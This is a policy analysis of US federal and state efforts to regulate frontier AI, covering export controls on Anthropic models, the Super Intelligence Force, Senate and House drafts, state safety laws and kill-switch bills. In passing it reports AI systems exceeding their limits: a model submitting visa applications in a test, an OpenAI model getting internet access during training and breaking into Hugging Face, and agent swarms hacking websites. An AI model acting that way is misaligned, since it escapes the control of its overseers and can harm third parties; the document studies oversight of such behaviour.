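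The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether it was legal. Just Security, a law and policy site, thought the most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets Commerce tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a license for activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to chipmakers about sales to China.

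An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog reports that Commerce also cited a provision on "interim controls" for emerging technology, and that its letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. According to the essay, Anthropic could plausibly defend itself under an exception for software that is already widely available. That exception seems to fit published weights better than Fable 5, which customers could use but not copy. The essay also questions whether there was an "export", since a foreign customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer while the model stays on the company's servers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also reports doubts about whether export law can control the mere use of a model.

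A court might never settle these doubts. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual judicial review for arbitrary action, so a company can argue little more than that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute. A developer that dislikes the Senate draft might still prefer it to the 2018 act, because the draft would give the developer a normal hearing in court.

Another limit of export controls is that they apply only to foreigners, so a company that could verify its users' citizenship could keep selling a dangerous model to 300 million Americans. June's directive worked as a full block only because Anthropic had no such verification system. If the next company to receive a directive has one, the directive may block only foreign users.

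Commerce's second existing power covers foreign technology and does not apply to an ordinary American developer. Under a 2019 executive order, the secretary can prohibit transactions that pose an undue risk and involve information technology or services from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. Commerce used this power in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. The department's rules cover using a product as well as buying it, so it could probably forbid Airbnb to run a Chinese model. But the order rests on an emergency-powers statute that protects the exchange of "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that protection to stop Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

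The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and direct scarce resources for national defense. A 2023 order by President Biden used the act's section on collecting information to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The president could revive the reporting requirement, which would resemble the Senate draft's proof request. But the act is meant to get companies to produce things, so using it to stop a company from selling something to the public would be hard to justify.

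So Trump is partly right. The government can quickly stop an American company's model if the company is unprepared, does not sue and has many foreign users. But it has no clear authority to stop a release within the United States, and no public standard for when to act. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, made a similar argument in an article four days after the directive. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes his article as saying that the government has enormous power to treat frontier AI as a security asset but no coherent legal framework for using it.

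### What the Super Intelligence Force requires

Trump's alternative to legislation is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force he announced on October 4. The name follows a September 29 executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The commerce secretary, who would have the central role under the Senate draft, is not among the task force's leaders.

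The task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It told companies to report rogue behavior and fix it immediately. Its leaders warned that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but they announced no penalty, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about February 12, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

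On December 3 the task force agreed on deadlines for safety commitments with the six companies that signed the September safety accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments from the White House's statement. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

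None of this is a condition for releasing a model. A company could hire its auditor on December 31, release a new model on January 2 and receive the first audit report in the summer without missing a deadline. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the companies have no deadline for finishing an audit and face no clear penalty for being late. No one has defined the "critical areas" in which the new controls are supposed to monitor model behavior.

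The deadlines depend on the companies' consent. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", while Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it nonbinding but says the meeting "adds heft". That seems fair, since the companies know what Commerce did to Anthropic in June, and few would want to be the first to embarrass the president. But such pressure works only on companies that signed or fear reprisals, and a company that gives in has no decision to challenge in court.

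### What a release block cannot reach

A release block works best on a model that an American company has finished but not yet released, and plans to offer from its own servers. It could do little about weights that are already public or new models from foreign developers such as Zhipu. When the June controls ended, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters there was "still a question mark" over how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

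Models that a company uses only internally are a bigger gap, because there is no release to block. On September 20, the OpenAI research model described earlier gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now runs frontier training without live internet access. A release block would not have applied here, and OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what to change and when it was safe to resume.

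OpenAI acted responsibly by most standards, but another company, or OpenAI in a closer race, might have carried on. To cover such a case, the Senate draft would have to let the government halt training or internal use, a much larger power than the one Rozen described. An official would need to know about the problem within hours, and a wrong order could interrupt work worth many millions of dollars. Even a narrower rule, requiring the government's agreement before a company resumed training after a serious escape, would go beyond blocking releases.

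The developer of a blocked model can still use it for research, including to build the next model, and someone can still try to steal it. If blocks became common, companies might keep their best models private for longer, and outsiders would learn less about what those models can do.

### Lost ground to China and misuse by a secretary

House Speaker Mike Johnson objected that a moratorium would mean losing ground to China. That objection is weaker against a release block, because the developer would lose revenue, customers and feedback but could keep training models and doing research. Three weeks without a product, as in June, would hardly affect the competition with China, but five months might. Investors would hesitate to finance expensive models that the government could keep off the market, and customers could turn to Chinese models that no one had tested.

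Some of the people with the most to lose commercially reject the objection. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as Boak reported. OpenAI would gain if the rules slowed its rivals more than itself, so Altman is not a neutral source. A better reply is that an American company's model can harm Americans whether or not China has a similar one, and that blocking a few models for short periods does little harm if the government chooses them well. Keeping the harm small depends on the quality of the testing and on deadlines for officials as well as companies.

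The danger of political misuse is harder to dismiss, because the government has already had a bitter dispute with one of the likely targets. Earlier this year the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. EFF, a digital rights group, calls this unconstitutional retaliation and notes that a court issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions. EFF sees the June export controls as an escalation of that retaliation. There is no public proof that the controls were retaliatory, but the secrecy around the evidence makes it hard to rule out.

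Others object to the method, whatever the motive. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the June directive amounted to the mandatory preclearance that Trump's executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier. The libertarian Cato Institute complains that no company could have foreseen the directive and that developers will now have to worry about further intervention. Loveless sets out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believe that foreigners can unlock a dangerous capability, the argument goes, the cautious course is to stop access first and debate the technical merits later.

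Loveless's argument is strong for the first few days, when officials may know something they cannot yet prove, but much weaker after a month. Congress could therefore let the secretary issue an emergency order that expires after, say, 14 days unless a judge extends it. The government would bear the burden of proof, and the secretary would have to state the reasons in writing and show the developer at least a summary of any classified evidence. That would preserve most of an order's speed and come closer to what *Freedman* may require.

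In June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the directive did not meet that description. Anthropic reportedly objects to the injunction power that the draft gives Commerce, but it could still support a power to block unsafe models in general.

A hostile secretary could still use a well-drafted law to harass a company, since even a 14-day block before a big launch is expensive. But the secretary can already do worse under the export laws, without a published standard and with hardly any review. The Senate draft would reduce that danger only if it stopped the secretary from using export controls to get around the new procedure. Otherwise, an official who expected to lose in court could send another letter like the one of June 12.

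## Blocking state laws

The Senate draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. An aide gave Rozen the example of designing nuclear or biological weapons. In the September 14 article, Rozen placed this clause in the part of the measure that involves the federal courts. The senators may have negotiated the two provisions together, but bills often group provisions without such a link.

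If the draft only stops enforcement, as reported, the state laws would stay on the books. A state could enforce its law again if Congress later repealed the clause or let it expire.

### Floors, ceilings and lawsuits

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also write a clause naming the kinds of state law it displaces, which lawyers call express preemption. Without such a clause, judges have to decide whether a company can obey both laws and whether the state law obstructs what Congress wanted.

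A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling for state laws. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, so California can require more than twice as much. Federal law on high-risk medical devices sets a ceiling, so states may not add their own safety requirements to a device once the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

A ceiling can also stop lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a heart catheter burst during an operation. The Supreme Court held that the clause on medical devices barred the suit, because a negligence claim under state law also imposes a requirement on the manufacturer. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a musician who had lost an arm after a drug injection keep her award because Congress had not written such a clause for prescription drugs.

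If the Senate draft's clause blocking state laws covered negligence claims, the families of people killed in an attack could not sue the developer under state law. They might have no claim under federal law either, because nobody has reported that the draft would let private individuals enforce the duty of care.

The aides described the clause in terms of the risks it covers, which invites arguments about a state law's purpose. In a 1983 case about nuclear power, *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*, the Supreme Court agreed that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but it upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state's reason was economic. A state could similarly defend a whistleblower rule as labor law, even if most of the whistleblowers worked on biological risks.

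### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three states have enacted comprehensive safety laws for frontier models, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. California's SB 53 is in force, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
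| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A developer that learned of an incident on the morning of Monday, January 4, would have to tell New York and Illinois by Thursday morning and California by January 19.

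All three laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that California's frameworks must cover matters such as the security of unreleased model weights and incident response. With each new model, a developer must also publish a transparency report that includes the results of its risk assessments.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. A federal block on releases could not reach these models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps the summaries out of public records.

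California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers. According to *AISN 63*, a newsletter on AI safety, employees in California can sue a developer that violates these protections. In Illinois, a large developer must give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no counterpart in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The bill's engrossed version, a text from before final passage, lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the pay may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer has 30 days to publish the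 report with appropriate redactions. The audit mainly checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

The fines are small, since $1 million is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. New York's original law allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature cut both by 90%. These laws work mainly by making companies write things down and disclose them, so that attorneys general, journalists and employees can hold the companies to what they wrote.

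### Which duties the clause would displace

The clause could block a small part of these laws or nearly all of them, depending on how much of the states' shared definition of catastrophic risk is covered by the clause's list.

If the federal list contained only biological and nuclear weapons, a developer could drop those subjects from the framework it files with California. The developer would still have to describe how it guards against cyberattacks and loss of control, and report incidents of both kinds. This division would be workable but odd, because Illinois could require a report within 72 hours about a model that stole money from a bank, but not about one that helped someone make anthrax.

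If the list matched the states' own definition, little of the state laws would be left, because the frameworks, incident reports, internal-use summaries and audits all depend on that definition. New York's registration rule might survive because it governs no particular risk. It requires large developers to disclose their owners and contacts every two years and to pay a share of the state's costs, though the office funded by those fees would have almost nothing left to supervise.

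The first reading better fits the aide's example and Cruz's public description. Under either reading, state laws on issues such as children's use of chatbots, political deepfakes and hiring software would probably remain in force, because they do not govern risks of this kind.

### The moratorium of 2025

Cruz's previous attempt to stop state AI laws was much broader. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Cruz rewrote the ban in the Senate as a condition for receiving broadband money, and at the end of June he agreed with Marsha Blackburn to shorten it to five years.

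The Blackburn-Cruz version exempted child safety laws and other "generally applicable" laws, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a Democratic press release from the Senate Commerce Committee, quotes a coalition of more than 130 organizations pointing out that many of these laws were written to deal with algorithms, so they burden AI systems by design and would not qualify.

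In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell argued that the amendment's wording would preempt state robocall laws because they treat machines differently from human callers. One such law is Arkansas's ban on automated dialing systems for telemarketing, in place since 1981. She also warned that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could use the broadband program to force states to accept the moratorium. The Senate draft would give new powers to the same office, which may help to explain her caution in 2026.

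Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune voted with the majority. The 2025 proposal would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. The draft those three senators negotiated a year later covers fewer risks and would at least create a federal duty.

### The executive order of December 2025

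After Congress refused to block state AI laws, President Trump tried to discourage them with an executive order in December 2025. An executive order cannot displace a state law without authority from Congress. The order therefore relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also directed officials to draft a preemption law for Congress to pass.

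A Supreme Court precedent makes the lawsuits harder to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all the farms it affected were in other states. A state can therefore often set rules for products sold within its borders, even if producers have to change how they operate elsewhere.

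New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that same month anyway. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, and Illinois enacted its law in July. The White House still needs Congress to remove these laws, and according to Insurance Journal, it asked for preemption legislation in March. Blackburn's draft from the same month would also preempt state laws. IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* quotes her promising to fix the "patchwork of state laws" without giving companies "AI amnesty".

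### Three years of preemption in the House draft

The House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would block for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* cites a document from Trahan's office that lists some of the laws affected, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The document calls the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "federalized", but the bill does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

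The line between development and deployment is hard to draw. Insurance Journal reports that, under the draft, states could not require companies to test models before releasing them. A state could argue that such a rule regulates deployment, because it applies to the release of a model and doesn't restrict what companies build. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that critics consider the rules on how companies build AI systems the most important ones for safety.

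The House draft would be stricter than the state laws in some ways. It would require two audits a year, compared with one in Illinois. A developer that skipped its audit for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, while the maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million. But the House draft would give developers 15 days to report most incidents, and New York and Illinois allow only three days.

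Under the House draft, state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards and choose to receive safety reports. The press reports mention no such role for states in the Senate draft, and no expiry date for its preemption clause.

According to the Institute for Law & AI (2026), Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill a "generational mistake" that turns today's floor into a federal ceiling.

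### The case for a single rule

A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. It can't easily build a separate version for Illinois, so the strictest state may in effect set the rule for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, made a similar appeal for a national standard when it praised the House draft.

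The California, New York and Illinois laws hardly conflict at present. Davis Wright Tremaine found that all three use the same basic template, and New York amended its law to match California's more closely. A developer can comply with all three by reporting every incident within 72 hours and hiring the auditor Illinois requires. Illinois also bars its cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

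Companies can reasonably worry about future state rules. Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules. Another state might require a license before training, or a test that no other state accepts.

The states have partly prepared for a federal law. California and New York can let developers follow federal incident reporting rules instead of state ones if the federal rules are at least as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports, and a breach of the federal rules would count as a breach of state law. The Illinois General Assembly set the further condition that the federal law require equivalent audits by an independent third party.

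The Senate draft, as reported, would meet none of these conditions. The press reports mention no incident reporting, and auditors sent by the commerce secretary are probably not independent third parties in Illinois's sense of the term. But Congress could add a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours, and companies might then need to follow only one set of reporting rules, even if the bill had no preemption clause.

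Preemption is easiest to defend for nuclear weapons. The relevant knowledge is largely classified and most state officials lack the clearances to judge a test, so states would give up little. A state lawsuit could also expose secrets. The case for preemption is weaker for cyberattacks and loss of control, where much of the evidence is not secret and a state attorney general can hire the same experts as a federal agency.

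### The demand for a federal floor

Cantwell, who may chair the Commerce Committee from January, has objected to replacing state laws with a weak federal standard, so she might support a strong enough one.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations went further in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, asking for a "strong floor" that would leave states free to add requirements. They also wrote that "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." That sentence alone would allow Congress to replace state laws with stronger federal standards, but a floor would not, because states could exceed even a strict federal rule.

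The signatories range from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, also signed, so he was defending his own law. The letter does not name the Senate draft, but it shows that many of the groups most eager for federal regulation would oppose the draft's preemption clause, even though they want the mandatory testing that comes with it.

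### Federal blocking power for state authority

None of the three state laws lets officials stop the release of a model because they consider it unsafe. The Senate draft would give the federal government this power, while removing the different duties that the state laws impose. A supporter could fairly say that the states would be giving up paperwork and small fines in exchange for a federal power that might stop a catastrophe.

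The state duties apply automatically, while the federal powers take effect only if the secretary uses them. Suppose the clause covered every catastrophic risk and the secretary never sent a proof request, an auditor or a blocking order. With five large developers, Illinois would lose about 20 summaries of internal risks and five audits a year, as well as the incident reports. Its attorney general could no longer fine a company for ignoring its own framework. The duty of care would still be federal law, but perhaps only the secretary could enforce it, and courts rarely force an agency to act.

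This could easily happen under a president who thinks existing powers are enough. Even a diligent secretary would be worse off without the states' information, because an incident report is often the best reason to send auditors. If Congress displaced the state laws without copying their reporting duties, its own blocking power would be harder to use well.

Older federal laws offer a way to reduce this risk. The workplace safety law of 1970 lets states regulate a hazard if no federal standard for it is in effect. A 2016 amendment to the Toxic Substances Control Act generally blocks new state restrictions on a chemical only after the Environmental Protection Agency has begun a formal evaluation of it or taken final action.

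The Senate draft could let states enforce their laws on a risk until the Commerce Department has issued a standard for it and begun testing models against that standard. Companies would dislike having to follow the state laws in the meantime, but that would give them a strong reason to press the secretary to act.

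## Earlier and rival federal proposals

Thune and Klobuchar had written an earlier bill that gave the commerce secretary power over AI systems, and aides said the Senate draft built on it. Since that earlier bill, members of both parties have proposed a federal office to review models before release, compulsory tests by the Energy Department, emergency shutdown orders, and waivers that would free AI companies from existing rules. The proposals differ most in who can stop a model, whether they can do so before or after release, what they must find first, and how the company can appeal.

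### The Thune-Klobuchar bill of 2023

The earlier bill is S. 3312, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024). Thune introduced it in November 2023 with Klobuchar as a co-sponsor. Cantwell, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, sent a revised version to the full Senate in December 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

S. 3312 classified AI systems by their use rather than their capabilities. A "high-impact" system made decisions about access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care, government services or insurance. A "critical-impact" system collected biometric data without consent, helped run critical infrastructure, or influenced criminal justice decisions. The use also had to threaten people's safety or rights. A bank's system for rejecting loan applicants could therefore have been high-impact, and a utility's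 system that used the same model to control part of the power grid could have been critical-impact. A public chatbot built on that model would have been in neither tier, even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

A company with a high-impact system would have had to send the commerce secretary a report before deploying it and every year afterwards. For a critical-impact system, the company would have had to assess the risks at least 30 days before release and report the assessment within 90 days of finishing it. A company that finished its assessment on March 1 and released the system on March 31 could therefore have waited until May 30 to report it.

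The closest provision in S. 3312 to the Senate draft's proof request let the secretary ask a company for more information about an assessment. But the company could withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, and a developer could plausibly classify most of its safety testing as one or the other. The bill also said that the secretary "may not prohibit" a company from offering a critical-impact system because of anything in the report or the extra information, so a company that reported a serious danger could still have offered its system if it broke no other rule.

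Those other rules were to be technical standards for testing critical-impact systems. The secretary would have written them with advice from a committee of companies, academics, consumer groups and others. Each company would have certified that its own systems complied, as American carmakers do for their cars, some of which regulators check later. A company could not have signed a certificate that it knew, or would have known with reasonable care, was false or misleading. The secretary could not have enforced a standard before issuing it, and new standards would normally have taken effect six months to a year after being issued.

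If a system broke a standard, the secretary would first have ordered the company to fix it. If the fix was inadequate, the secretary could have fined the company up to $300,000 or twice the value of the product, whichever was greater. The secretary could have banned deployment only if the company had broken the law intentionally. The original Senate text limited this ban to critical-impact systems, but the committee extended it to high-impact ones and gave the secretary a general power to investigate. A ban would not have needed a judge's approval, and the bill created no special appeal, so a company would have had to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge one.

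As reported, the Senate draft, like S. 3312, puts the commerce secretary in charge and relies partly on the company's own account of its precautions. The use of auditors could be a stronger version of the earlier bill's power to investigate. The duty of care, the preemption of state law and the focus on the most capable models are new. The power to block a model because the model itself is dangerous is also new, and S. 3312 came close to ruling it out. None of the reports mention self-certification, and the aides did not tell Roll Call which parts of S. 3312 had survived.

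The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, had asked for some of these changes in its critique of S. 3312. It wanted the critical-impact tier to include advanced general-purpose systems and the secretary to be able to keep a system off the market if the reported information showed an unacceptable risk.

### Romney's review office

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill, is a closer precedent for the power to block models. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it with four colleagues on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress and his own term ended, so it had no time to pass. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Sen. Maggie Hassan's office called it the first bill to deal only with extreme national security risks from AI.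 Its text covers many points that the reports on the Senate draft leave unclear.

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The office would have designed a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and set a baseline for how far a person could get in creating such a threat without a frontier model. Developers would have run the test themselves and sent the office the results before release.

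The under secretary could then review the model for up to 90 days and prohibit its deployment if it posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. A model with dangerous knowledge could therefore pass if its safeguards were good enough. After a prohibition, the developer would receive an explanation and could request a second review, which could take another 90 days. It could also appeal to the commerce secretary, who would have 90 days to decide. All three stages together could take about nine months. The bill gave developers no special route to court, whereas Rozen's sources said that the Senate draft would let them challenge a block in court.

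Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The bill also allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, but executives of a large company would probably have worried more about prison.

The text required developers to test a model and notify the office before release, but it did not clearly require them to wait for the review. It banned deployment only of models that the under secretary had already prohibited. Unless Commerce used its power to set timelines, a developer could have published a model's weights the same day it filed its test results. The Senate draft would need an explicit waiting period to avoid the same problem.

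Romney's bill authorized $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal federal pay scale. That would have helped the office compete with AI companies for specialists, although 50 people is not many to review every frontier model for five kinds of risk.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's compulsory tests

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. Under the bill, the energy secretary would run a testing program, and developers of advanced systems would have to take part and give the testers the information they needed. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, the same minimum as in Blackburn's draft.

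Developers must take part in the Energy Department's testing, and the ban applies only to those that do not. If the department found that a model could plan a biological attack, a developer that had cooperated could still release it.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, testers would check whether AI models could copy themselves, automate AI development, be turned into weapons, or scheme, which means pursuing hidden aims against people's wishes. The results would help Congress decide what to do next. The energy secretary would have 360 days to use them to recommend a permanent oversight system, including standards, certification and licensing.

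Collecting evidence before creating a licensing system makes sense because Congress would then know more about which tests work. But Congress would need to pass a second law before anyone could block a dangerous model. That could take years, given how hard the first has been to pass, and the models originally tested would be long out of date by then.

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote on the bill, but there is no sign that they got one. According to Solender, they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". By then the bill had been with Cruz's committee for almost a year and Cruz was negotiating a competing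 draft, so the two senators needed his help or a way around the committee.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page discussion draft in June with four other House members, two from each party, as Roll Call reported. Much of it had little to do with dangerous models. For example, it would have required employers to say in mass layoff notices if AI was a substantial factor. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists published safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed private auditors, fines, and court injunctions that federal and state attorneys general could seek against a developer that broke these rules. It mentions no power to stop a release on the grounds that the model itself is dangerous.

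The bill that followed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, text dated July 22), does let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. Between the two texts, Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. Those events may explain the change.

Most of the bill still concerns disclosure. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the June draft. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it, and send Commerce a summary of the risks from their internal models every three months.

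Only the largest companies, with billions of dollars in both revenue and AI spending, would have to hire an independent verification organization. To get a license from Commerce, the organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. A new under secretary for AI security could order extra assessments, for instance after an incident. An organization could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

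The assessors would ask whether a developer's safeguards are good enough that the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. This test resembles Hand's formula for reasonable care but can be much more lenient, because a very useful model could pass even if its developer had skipped cheap and effective precautions. In the earlier example, Hand's formula required a $50 million safety program because it prevented $100 million in expected damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model with $10 billion in expected benefits would pass without the program, because its benefits are far greater than the $100 million risk.

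If the assessors find a weakness, the developer has 14 days to tell them what it will do about it. The assessors then have seven days to judge the plan, and Commerce must receive the results within 30 days of the original report. Developers could be liable for up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing these deadlines or misleading Commerce. The section on assessments sets no fine for leaving a weakness unfixed, although Commerce could write rules that require corrective action.

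The emergency orders are for more serious cases. If the assessors conclude that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", they must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral. The secretary must consult the under secretary before making a finding, but does not need the under secretary's agreement. The finding must be in writing, give facts and reasons, and apply any relevant test methods the secretary has published. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary basis before making the finding.

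An order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, so the developer has to stop before contesting it, as it would under a Senate draft that let an official issue the block. The order must include the conditions under which the secretary would lift it and, if the developer could remove the danger, how to do so. Orders can lapse, and the bill allows them to be set aside, limited or suspended.

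This power is broader in one respect than the one Rozen reported. It would have covered the OpenAI research model that got onto the internet during training in September, even though OpenAI was not about to release it. It is also more flexible, because an order can apply to particular users or depend on specific safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could have let Fable 5 stay available in June if Anthropic added a better filter.

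The word "imminent" may limit the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A secretary could argue that the risk exists today even if the disaster might be years away. Developers would reply that this reading makes "imminent" nearly meaningless, and a court might agree. But courts usually follow the definitions Congress writes, so a senator who wants a power limited to emergencies should not copy this definition.

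Trahan said in September that the bill would make Commerce responsible for AI safety, so that the public could follow the work, instead of leaving it to the security agencies. That is partly right, since developers would have to publish summaries and redacted copies of the assessments, but the versions Commerce receives would be exempt from public records requests.

### The kill-switch bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a different kind of emergency bill on July 23. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control.

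A company without a kill switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. Over a year, the larger fine would total $7.3 billion, which even OpenAI could not easily pay. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, so the department would largely set the limits of its own emergency power. Roll Call's report does not mention any way to appeal.

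Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong. Commerce's export controls stopped two of Anthropic's models in June, but only because the company could turn them off. If a model copied itself to outside servers, an order to its developer might not stop it.

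Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a bill on September 16 that would also require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, mentions no official who could order a company to use the mechanism. If no official could, the bill would do little about a company that wanted to keep its model running, though it would help one that wanted to shut its model down.

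A kill switch makes most sense for models that run on a company's own servers, because people who download a model's weights could remove the switch. If either bill covered open-weight models without an exception, it could effectively ban publishing them.

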